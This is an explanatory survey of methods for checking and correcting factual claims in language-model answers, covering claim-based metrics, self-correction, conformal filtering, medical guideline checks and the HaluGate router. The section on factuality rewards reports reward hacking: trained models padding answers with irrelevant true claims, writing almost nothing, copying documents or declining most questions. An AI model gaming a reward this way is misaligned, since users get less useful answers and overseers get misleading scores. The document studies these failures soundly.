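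precision = answer claims that the reference supports / all answer claims

recall = reference claims that the answer supports / all reference claims

The score is the F1 of precision and recall. If both texts have ten claims and the answer gets two wrong, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. Gharsallah and colleagues also built a cheaper version, in which an open model splits the texts into claims and an entailment model compares them.

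They compared these pipelines with LLM judges, which were given the same reference answer and scored each answer with a whole number from 1 to 5. The table shows two correlations between the amount of damage and the score. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores and is −1 if the score falls with every increase in damage.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
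| Splitting and entailment | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Splitting and entailment | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that pipelines track factual damage better than judges do. The judges were all open models, most of them small, so the table gives little evidence of how well a leading commercial model would judge. Llama 3.3 70B is a fairer comparison because it was tested in both roles. It did better when it only split the text (−0.83) than when it judged the whole answer (−0.74), and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The judges' coarse scale is probably not the main reason for the gap, because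 a judge that always gave the five versions 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 would still have a Pearson correlation of −0.94.

The test also favours the pipelines because the program damages an answer by replacing more and more of its details, and RAGAS scores an answer by counting the claims that still match. At the last step, about 20% of the details remain, and the RAGAS score is about 0.2. A judge might reasonably care more about which details are wrong. The American independence answer responds to the question of whom the United States won its independence from, and it stays correct on that point until the fourth step. A user who only wanted to know that would find the first three damaged versions almost equally good.

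To check the damaged answers, two evaluators compared the program's versions with an expert's for 20 questions and chose which better fitted the intended level of damage. Their kappa was only 0.11, but this is less worrying than it looks because the choice is close to arbitrary if the two versions are equally good. They made the same choice in 41 of 80 cases and preferred opposite versions in only two. One evaluator rejected both versions three times, and the other never did. The check suggests that the program's errors are about as suitable as an expert's, but 20 questions is a small sample, and nobody tested whether readers would rank the damage in the same order.

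The biggest obstacle for an operator is that a new question has no reference answer. A document can replace the reference answer when calculating precision, as in FActScore. Recall is harder, because a long document contains many facts that a good answer should leave out. Splitting may also be less useful against a document, as the MiniCheck experiments suggested. The result is therefore more useful for choosing a metric for tests before release than for checking live traffic.

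### How the two results fit together

The last two studies seem to conflict. Ramprasad and Wallace found a prompted language model to be the most reliable checker, while Gharsallah and colleagues found prompted judges weaker than pipelines, including those built on an entailment model.

They measured different things, however. Padding and paraphrasing test whether a score stays the same when the facts don't change, while planted errors test whether it falls when the facts are changed. A checker can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a program that gives every answer 0.7 would be unaffected by padding but could never detect an error. Gharsallah and colleagues make the same point and acknowledge that they did not test harmless edits.

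The two studies also used GPT-4o-mini differently. It was the judge in the padding study but worked inside the RAGAS pipeline in the damage study. No one has shown that it would perform worse as a judge than that pipeline, or that the pipeline would resist padding. RAGAS might resist it fairly well, since padding that adds a claim missing from the reference would lower precision. The version with an entailment model could be more vulnerable. An operator choosing a checker would need to run both tests on its own documents, using some answers with planted errors and others with only new wording or padding.

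### When the score becomes a reward

Padding matters more when a developer trains a model on the score, because the model can learn to pad if padding raises the score. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples answers, scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward based on VeriScore, which searches the web for each claim. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is

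R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

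| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second trained model had the best precision and the most supported claims, but its answers were the least helpful. It had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the judge to the reward largely fixed this but slightly lowered precision. Chen and colleagues measured these gains with automatic scores and did not have people check the answers.

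The first term alone encourages longer answers. Precision is 80% whether 4 of 5 claims are supported or 40 of 50, but the term rises from 4/6 (0.67) to 40/51 (0.78). Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out this bias in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including this one, and then compared all five on the same Llama model. None improved substantially on the original model.

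One general-purpose method, FAITH, uses a reward that works only for short questions. The model trained with it had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote almost nothing, averaging 0.4 supported claims compared with the original model's 12. Chen and colleagues' method produced true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, and its reward rose with the number of such claims. But 36% was the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers, so this run doesn't show that training caused the irrelevant claims. The run also used only a tenth of the published training steps, so it is weak evidence against the gains originally reported.

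VeriScore was an unreliable basis for comparing the methods. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. They also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on this score would often lose reward for claims that the evidence supports.

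Other attempts to fix the reward led to new shortcuts. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned to avoid errors by giving very brief answers. Rewarding the number of claims made the answers longer, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the rewards tested on three benchmarks. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that training on VeriScore made answers vaguer, while a pass-or-fail reward reduced errors and kept the detail.

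A model rewarded for groundedness can score well by copying the document, because copied sentences are rarely unsupported. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a copying penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions, and the share of empty content rose to 67.4%. A penalty for moving too far from the original model also led to shorter answers and more refusals.

A checker that is accurate on ordinary drafts can still be a poor reward for training a model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect automatic checks in training, concludes that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many answers, but training can teach a model to exploit a consistent one. An operator that keeps generating drafts until one passes creates a milder version of the same problem,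 because it selects drafts that the checker overrates along with good ones.

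## Rewriting or deleting doubtful claims before delivery

After a check flags a doubtful claim in a draft, the pipeline can rewrite the claim or delete it. A rewrite can replace an error with the right fact, but it can also introduce a new error. Deletion avoids that risk, but the user gets a shorter answer and sometimes no answer. Chain-of-Verification rewrites the draft, while conformal factuality deletes claims and provides a statistical guarantee about those that remain.

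### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check and revise its own draft without documents or a search engine. In their example, a user asks for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It reads the draft and writes checking questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
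3. It answers each question: Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It writes a new list, keeping Trump and leaving out the other two.

In the better versions of the method, the model answers the questions in step 3 without seeing the draft. If it could see a draft that listed Clinton among politicians born in New York, it would be more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born, and the check might repeat the error.

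Only about 17% of the names in the model's draft lists were correct, but when asked the checking questions separately, it answered about 70% of them correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, which repeat the draft's claim and so partly undo the benefit of hiding it from the model. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated.

The main tests used Llama 65B. The table covers 56 requests for lists of people by profession and birthplace, and a set of biographies scored with the automatic version of FActScore.

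| Version | Precision, lists | Correct names per list | Wrong names per list | FActScore, biographies | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Each question answered alone, draft hidden | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Draft hidden, plus a comparison step | – | – | – | 71.4 | 12.3 |

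Hiding the draft helped modestly on both tasks. On the biographies, a larger gain came from an extra step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks contradictions before revising.

On the lists, the version with the draft hidden lost about a third of the correct names, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct content relatively small. It left an average of 0.38 correct names per list, which is of little use. The best version of the method did much better on the biographies, removing about half of the unsupported facts and very few of the supported ones. Multiplying the score by the number of facts gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per draft, compared with 8.8 and 3.5 after revision.

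Revision can also add correct content. On 418 questions with several short answers each, hiding the draft raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46.

These drafts came from an old model that made many errors, so a current model would have less to gain. The method also can't fix an error that the model repeats when asked about it separately. For very rare facts, PerplexityAI, which could search the web, still scored higher.

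### Asking a model to review its own answer

An approach that uses fewer resources is to show the model its answer and ask it to look for mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using school mathematics and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The model answered each question, criticised its answer, and then answered again with the criticism available to it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

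| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction used the correct answer to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the program kept it, so a review could never make it worse. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but a pipeline that checks live traffic can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answers.

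Huang and colleagues also found that extra calls to the model could be used better than in a debate, where several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On mathematics problems, debate reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while choosing the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Newer models are better at correcting themselves. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and found that self-correction improved results on every benchmark when the models were pooled. The largest gains came on logic puzzles whose solutions a model can easily check. On these puzzles, a review removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

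On other tasks, up to 13% of answers went from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions right at first and 13.5% after a review. But in the review it changed most of its original correct answers to wrong ones (8.5 of the 11 percentage points) and got other questions right instead, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

Stav and colleagues found that reviews helped more on the subtasks of one reasoning benchmark where answers were easier to verify. This suggests that reviews may help less with factual claims, since rereading "born in 1980" does little to show that the correct year is 1978. However, they did not test long answers.

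Part of the difficulty may be that the model treats its own text differently. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models corrected errors in text presented as someone else's but left the same errors alone in their own output. This suggests that a model may review its own draft better if the draft is presented as text from an outside source.

RARR, which Gao, Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks the draft against outside evidence instead. It writes questions about the draft, runs them through a search engine and edits the passages that conflict with the results. It is designed to leave the rest unchanged. Because the edits depend on the search results, an outdated page could lead RARR to replace a correct claim with a false one. Dhuliawala and colleagues expected search to improve their method too, but did not test this.

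### Deleting claims with a chosen error rate

An operator that deletes doubtful claims has to choose a score threshold, and a checker's raw scores don't show how many errors a given threshold will let through. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to control an error rate. If the operator chooses a rate of 10%, the method finds a threshold at which, on average, at most 10% of answers still contain a false claim after deletion.

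The operator collects n calibration answers, whose claims people have already labelled true or false. A checker gives every claim a support score, and the pipeline keeps only those scoring above a threshold t.

Suppose one calibration answer has five claims:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | True |
| B | 0.90 | True |
| C | 0.70 | False |
| D | 0.60 | True |
| E | 0.30 | False |

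At a threshold of 0.70, the pipeline keeps A and B, which are true, but removes D, which is also true, along with C, which is false. Any lower threshold would keep C, so the lowest safe threshold for this answer, r, is 0.70, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. If an answer has no false claims, r is the bottom of the scale.

Repeating this for every calibration answer gives n values, r₁ to rₙ. The method sorts them from smallest to largest and uses the value at position k as the threshold q for new answers:

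k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and a = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value.

The reason this works is a counting argument. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, r_new, though nobody knows it because nobody has labelled the answer. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, r_new is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when all the values are sorted together. It is no larger than q exactly when it falls in one of the first k positions, so

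P(r_new ≤ q) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − a

Whenever r_new ≤ q, every claim that scores above q is true. In the example, r_new is equally likely to take any of 100 positions, and r_new ≤ q in 90 of them, so the probability is 90%. The argument assumes that no two values are equal, so Mohri and Hashimoto add tiny random noise to the scores to break ties.

The same formula gives the minimum number of labelled answers the operator needs. If k is larger than n, no calibration value is high enough and the pipeline must delete everything. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 labelled answers, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

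### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is the chance that a filtered answer contains no false claim. It is an average over questions like those used for calibration, so it doesn't mean each answer has a 90% chance of being correct. If half the questions concern famous people and half obscure ones, the filter could succeed on 98% of the first group and 82% of the second and still meet the target.

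The 90% target success rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. An operator usually labels one set and keeps using the same threshold, which will be too low if the answers in that set are unusually easy. With 99 answers, the true success rate would typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

The guarantee depends on what the labellers counted as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research. They accepted factual and subjective claims and rejected false and unverifiable ones. If an operator's labellers had checked answers against the shop's outdated page, the guarantee would be only that answers agree with that page.

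GPT-4 then joined the remaining claims into readable prose. The guarantee covers this text only if the rewriting adds nothing. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the scores are. It would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then have to delete far more true claims.

### How much text survives

In their main tests, Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by sampling five more answers and counting how many supported it, much as SelfCheckGPT does. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims. Deleting around half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. On Natural Questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by roughly 15 percentage points, from about 75%. On mathematics problems, the same gain required deleting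 about 10% of the claims.

The shorter answers can still be useful. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching. But a biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera lost all its claims, so the user would have received only an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine.

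### Guarantees for kinds of question

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, argue that an average guarantee can hide poor results on the most important questions, and that the filter removes too much text. They address the first problem by letting the threshold depend on the question. The operator chooses groups, such as medical specialties, and the method aims for

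P(answer is acceptable | question is in group G) = 1 − a

for every group G. With a few separate groups, an operator could do this by sorting the calibration values for each group separately. Cherian and colleagues use a form of regression that also handles overlapping groups and other features of the question.

They tested this on 8,516 biographies by GPT-3.5, grouped by how often the person's Wikipedia page had been viewed. With one threshold for everyone, the success rate varied with the person's popularity. With the new method, it stayed close to the target in each group because the filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. But the scores were so weakly related to truth here that the team counted a biography with up to three false claims as acceptable.

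A combination of four scores, trained to keep as many claims as possible, raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39% on medical questions with a 90% target, which still means deleting most of each answer.

Their other remedy is to lower the target when a strict one would delete too much. The program chooses a target probability for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports it with the answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. In these tests, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured success rates well.

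This is more honest than delivering the full answer without comment, but at 63%, more than a third of such answers contain at least one unsupported claim. An operator may reasonably decide not to deliver a medical answer with that label. The support labels for individual claims were also weak, because GPT-3.5 decided whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written many of the reference answers.

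*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem with a single threshold. Mistral 7B's answers about inventions exceeded the 80% target, while its answers about landmarks fell short. Adapting the threshold to the question made the results more even.

### When the questions or the evidence change

Groups don't help if new answers differ from the calibration answers in a way the operator did not foresee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this with models that received a reference text for each question. They set the threshold using GPT-4's labelled claims from the original study, then applied it to answers from the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, with the largest drop in mathematics. An operator that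 replaces its model should therefore label answers from the new model and set the threshold again.

They also replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the success rate fell sharply. Putting enough false claims into the calibration answers restored the success rate but left many more answers empty. In practice, the operator would have to know in advance how common such errors will be.

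Larger models did not reliably produce better scores. A small entailment model that read the whole reference text matched or beat prompted language models on the biographies with a small fraction of the computation.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the filter to a system that searches up to three times, using the results of each search to write the next query. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, this rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, counting empty answers as supported. The table shows what remained of the answers after filtering at that target.

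| Model and questions | Claims kept | Answers with any text left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 8% | 22% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 15% | 32% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 28% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 5% | 11% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 4% | 10% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 31% | 48% | 95% |

GPT-4o-mini's results on Natural Questions show that the headline rate can be misleading. With an 80% target, 65% of its answers had some text left, and 70% of those were fully supported. Raising the target to 95% left text in only 10% of answers, yet the fully supported share of those rose only to 72%.

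The small calibration set and the 95% target probably made the losses worse. Each threshold came from only 30 calibration answers, and for a 95% target the formula gives 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The threshold was therefore the highest of the 30 values, so a single answer with a high-scoring false claim could make the filter delete most claims in the other answers.

The scores were also crude. Each claim's score was its similarity to a document multiplied by the question's similarity to that document, using whichever document gave the highest product. A false claim can closely resemble a document, so a checker that tests whether documents support the claim might keep more of the true claims. The labels came from the same language model that wrote the answers, so they are less reliable than labels from people.

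### Correcting medical answers from guidelines

Deleting a wrong drug dose leaves a doctor without the right one. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested a pipeline that looks for the correct information and rewrites the claim:

1. GPT-4o answers a question using passages from medical guidelines.
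2. It splits the answer into claims, usually about seven.
3. For each claim, the program retrieves seven new passages, and GPT-4o labels the claim true or false.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the false claims and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It writes a new answer that includes the corrections.

The question itself also counts as evidence in step 3. Otherwise the pipeline would reject details about the patient that no guideline could contain.

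Medical raters compared the original and corrected answers to 215 questions. Some questions came from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss how to treat individual cancer patients. The last two columns concern single claims.

| Question set | Questions | Answers improved | Answers made worse | False claims caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to design the pipeline | 50 | 20% | 8% | 78% | 66% |
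| Prostate and breast cancer, new questions | 60 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tumour board cases | 40 | 50% | 7.5% | 46% | 85% |
| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% | 52% | 86% |

In total, about 41 answers improved and nine got worse. Most of the rest did not change, often because the pipeline found nothing to correct. On the three sets the team did not use to design the pipeline, it missed about half of the false claims, so a doctor still needs to review corrected answers.

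The tumour board result is the most encouraging because those questions are closest to real clinical work. Vladika and colleagues suggest that the other questions left less to correct because the guidelines often answered them directly. But the tumour board ratings came from one medically trained member of the research team, supervised by a colleague. Four physicians independently rated the 60 new cancer questions, where the gain was much smaller. All four agreed in 85% of cases, though multi-rater kappa was only 0.16, partly because nearly all the labels were the same.

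The abstract also reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%. A different model, MedGemma 27B, reached that rate on the questions used to design the pipeline. GPT-4o detected between 0% and 50% of what the raters classed as hallucinations, a narrower category than false claims. The raters put only about 1% or 2% of claims in that category, so each of these detection rates is based on a handful of claims.

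Whether correction helped depended on the model. On the design questions, MedGemma improved 30% of its answers and made 6% worse. Qwen 3 32B improved 18% and made 16% worse. OpenBioLLM 70B, a model trained for medicine, made more answers worse (10%) than better (4%). Some models also introduced errors into true claims. When Llama 3 70B wrongly flagged a true claim, half of its rewrites were false.

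Vladika and colleagues then compared their pipeline with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without checking each claim against the guidelines. They used GPT-4o to grade the answers on AMEGA, a benchmark with 1,337 scoring criteria drawn from medical guidelines.

| Model | Original answer | Claim-by-claim correction | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
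| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

The small models improved most with claim-by-claim correction, while GPT-4o improved more with Self-Refine. The benchmark scores probably also depend on how many of the criteria an answer covers, which may explain why GPT-4o's result seems to contradict the earlier evidence against self-correction. Self-Refine's general review can add missing advice, whereas claim-by-claim correction only changes what the draft already says. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method leaves fewer false claims.

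The full pipeline uses about ten times as many tokens as the original answer, which makes it slow and expensive for ordinary chat. GPT-4o also writes, checks and corrects the same answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which tests a similar design, warns that if developers treat such a checker's verdicts as the truth, its mistakes will distort every later measurement unnoticed.

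## HaluGate: a check built into a serving system

HaluGate is designed to check live requests within a fraction of a second, unlike claim-by-claim correction. It is part of the vLLM Semantic Router, open-source software that chooses which of several language models handles each request. Every question and answer passes through the router, so HaluGate can check answers without changes to the models or the application. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *vLLM Semantic Router*, and most of the measurements come from vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a December 2025 post by the router's developers.

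### One request through three stages

In the post's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The language model queries a tool, a landmark database, which returns the dates 1887–1889, a height of 330 metres and the location, Paris. The model then answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

1. **The gate** reads only the question. A small classifier decides whether it calls for a fact-check, and here its confidence is 0.87, above the default threshold of 0.6. A request for a poem about autumn would skip the other two stages.
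2. **The detector** reads the tool's result, the question and the answer in one pass. It flags each token of the answer that it considers unsupported with a confidence of at least 0.8, then joins neighbouring tokens into spans. Here the spans are "1950" and "500 meters".
3. **The explainer**, an entailment model, compares each span with the tool's result. Both spans contradict it, which is the most serious grade. If the database had returned no height, "500 meters" would be unsupported but not contradicted, and would get a lower grade. If the tool's result supports a span after all, the router drops the flag.

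The entailment model in the third stage needs more than a bare "1950", which is not a statement. In the post's illustration, the model receives "built in 1950". An operator would have to make sure that the flagged spans include such context.

The detector is weak on its own, with an F1 of 59% on unsupported text. The developers acknowledge that it misses nearly half of the hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model may improve precision by removing wrong flags, but it can't improve recall because it can't find anything the detector missed. The developers also tried a single model that would find and classify errors in one step, but its F1 was only 21.7%. Neither source gives an accuracy for the three stages together, and Liu, Chen and colleagues list tests on standard benchmarks as in preparation.

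### What the gate saves

The gate is there to save work. The average cost of a request is

E[cost] = C_gate + p · (C_detector + k · C_explainer)

where p is the share of requests that the gate sends on and k is the average number of flagged spans in their answers. The post gives median times of 12 milliseconds for the gate, 45 for the detector and 18 for each span the explainer reads, plus 1 for extracting the tool's result. With one flagged span, everything after the gate takes 64 milliseconds. If half of the requests are factual, the average is 12 + 0.5 × 64 = 44 milliseconds, which is 31% less than checking every answer.

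The saving shrinks as the share of factual questions grows. vLLM estimates that about 35% of requests are not factual, which gives an average of 54 milliseconds per request, a saving of 16%. The post claims a 72.2% efficiency gain at that share, but skipping 35% of the checks can't save more than 35% of the checking time. With these times, the gate saves time only if at least 19% of requests skip the check (12/64).

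The gate is more useful for long documents. With 16,000 tokens of context, the detector takes about 365 milliseconds, and a gate that skips half of the requests cuts the average checking time by 47%. But the gate may be slower than the 12 milliseconds the post reports on an ordinary processor. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured a median of 55 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, checking in the first example would take 87 milliseconds on average, longer than running the detector on every request. The router runs the gate alongside its other classifiers, though, so users may not notice the extra time.

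The post gives a total delay of 76 to 162 milliseconds for an answer that goes through all three stages. The lower figure is the sum of the stages' medians and the upper one is the sum of their 99th percentiles, so both are rough. Each additional flagged span adds about 18 milliseconds to the median. Running the check only on a CPU may be too slow for long documents. A related but larger classifier in the router took 2.7 seconds to read 4,096 tokens on a CPU and 0.06 seconds on a GPU.

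The post compares HaluGate with a GPT-4 judge that takes two to five seconds. That comparison is now dated, since the decision models tested in October 2026 took only about 0.3 seconds per answer.

### What the gate lets through

An error has to get past the gate before the detector can see it, so the recalls multiply:

total recall = gate recall × detector recall × share of correct flags that the explainer keeps

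The post reports 96.4% accuracy for the gate on validation data, but doesn't give its recall. If half of the validation questions were factual, the gate could have missed between 0% and 7.2% of the factual ones. The detector's F1 and precision imply a recall of about 53%, so total recall is 49% to 53% if the explainer never drops a correct flag, and lower if it does. These rates are for pieces of text. The chance of flagging at least one error in a bad answer may be higher, because an answer with several errors gives the detector several chances.

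The detector is therefore the main limit at present, but the gate would matter more if the detector improved. With a detector that caught 90% of errors, a gate that missed a fifth of factual questions would reduce total recall to 72%.

The gate could easily do worse on live traffic than on its validation data. The developers trained it on question-answering datasets as examples that need checking, and on story prompts, code and opinion requests as examples that don't. Real requests mix the two. "Write a friendly email telling my customer how long she has to return the kettle" is a writing task, but the email will contain a deadline that may be wrong. The developers also labeled programming help as not needing a check, although a model can use a function that doesn't exist.

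### After a flag, and when there is no context

HaluGate doesn't rewrite answers. The operator chooses one of four actions:

- **Block:** the router rejects the answer and returns an error.
- **Header:** the router delivers the answer unchanged and lists the flagged spans in its HTTP headers, data that travels with a web response but that users don't normally see. The application then has to decide whether to show a warning or call a reviewer.
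- **Body:** the router puts a warning in front of the text.
- **None:** the router only records the result.

Without a tool result or a document, the second and third stages have nothing to compare the answer with. If a model gives Einstein's birth year as 1900 from memory, HaluGate can't detect the error. It can still mark the answer as factual but unverified, which is more honest than letting it pass as checked. If an application's model rarely uses tools, most of its factual answers would carry this label, and users might soon ignore it.

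When there is a tool result, HaluGate, like any groundedness check, treats it as the truth.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's services

Amazon sells a similar check as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for AI applications. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check gives every answer a grounding score and a relevance score. The operator sets a threshold for each score, between 0 and 0.99, and the service can block any answer that scores below either threshold.

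Suppose the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and a user asks for Japan's capital. "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but not grounded, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but doesn't answer the question. In a harder example from the documentation, a bank's late-payment charge is 23.99%. If the chatbot gives 23.99% as the card's *transaction* charge, the answer is ungrounded even though the number appears in the source. HaluGate has no equivalent of the relevance score.

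The service has two tiers. The older, default tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The newer one allows for these and scores differently worded answers with the same meaning more consistently. The same answer can get different scores in the two tiers, and AWS advises operators to retest their thresholds before switching. Both tiers accept at most 100,000 characters of source text and 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) of answer. The documentation gives no accuracy figures.

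Amazon also offers Automated Reasoning checks, which turn a written policy into logical rules and test whether an answer agrees with them, rather than giving it a score. If the shop requires returns to arrive within 14 days, an answer allowing a return on day 20 breaks the rule. This method suits fixed policies better than open questions, and it depends on translating both the policy and the answer correctly into logic.

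Microsoft's groundedness detection, part of its Azure cloud, compares an answer with supplied sources. It can also rewrite unsupported text to match those sources, even where they are out of date. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* describes another production system that detects and rewrites errors. It uses a decision tree to combine several detectors, and its developers say response time is one of the main difficulties.

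### Tests from outside the two companies

Few tests of these services come from groups without a commercial interest. The closest is by Shelf, a knowledge-management company, which ran Microsoft's detector on a set of questions and answers, including some answers that had been deliberately permuted. The detector caught 35% of the permuted answers, and 73% of its flags were correct. The service may have changed since, but a detector that misses almost two-thirds of errors would be a poor final check.

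*HalluMix* (2025) is a broader test that compares seven open and commercial detectors on 6,500 examples from several kinds of task. The best detector, Quotient Detections, is the benchmark makers' own product and reached an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.84. *Introducing HalluMix* calls the dataset balanced. If that means half of the examples are hallucinated, flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.67. Results differed substantially between short and long contexts, so a detector's average score may not hold for a product that works from long documents.

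Vendors' rankings need the same caution. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks the company's own detector first at 0.77, ahead of MiniCheck (0.75) and Microsoft's service (0.65), but also reports that the company's detector takes about eight times as long as Microsoft's. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tests Amazon's and Microsoft's services alongside a competing detector that Blue Guardrails sells.

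### Why the rate at 5% false alarms matters more than AUROC

An operator can use only one threshold at a time, and when most answers are true, it has to be one with few false alarms. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Two checkers can therefore both have an AUROC of 0.85 but differ widely in how many false answers they catch at a 5% false-alarm rate. The first, the yes-or-no checker from the opening example, catches 80% of false answers and flags 10% of true ones. To get down to 5% false alarms, the operator would have to ignore half of its flags at random, which would cut its recall to 40%. The second gives 70% of false answers a higher risk score than any true answer but can't tell the remaining false answers from true ones. At 5% false alarms, it catches about 71% of false answers.

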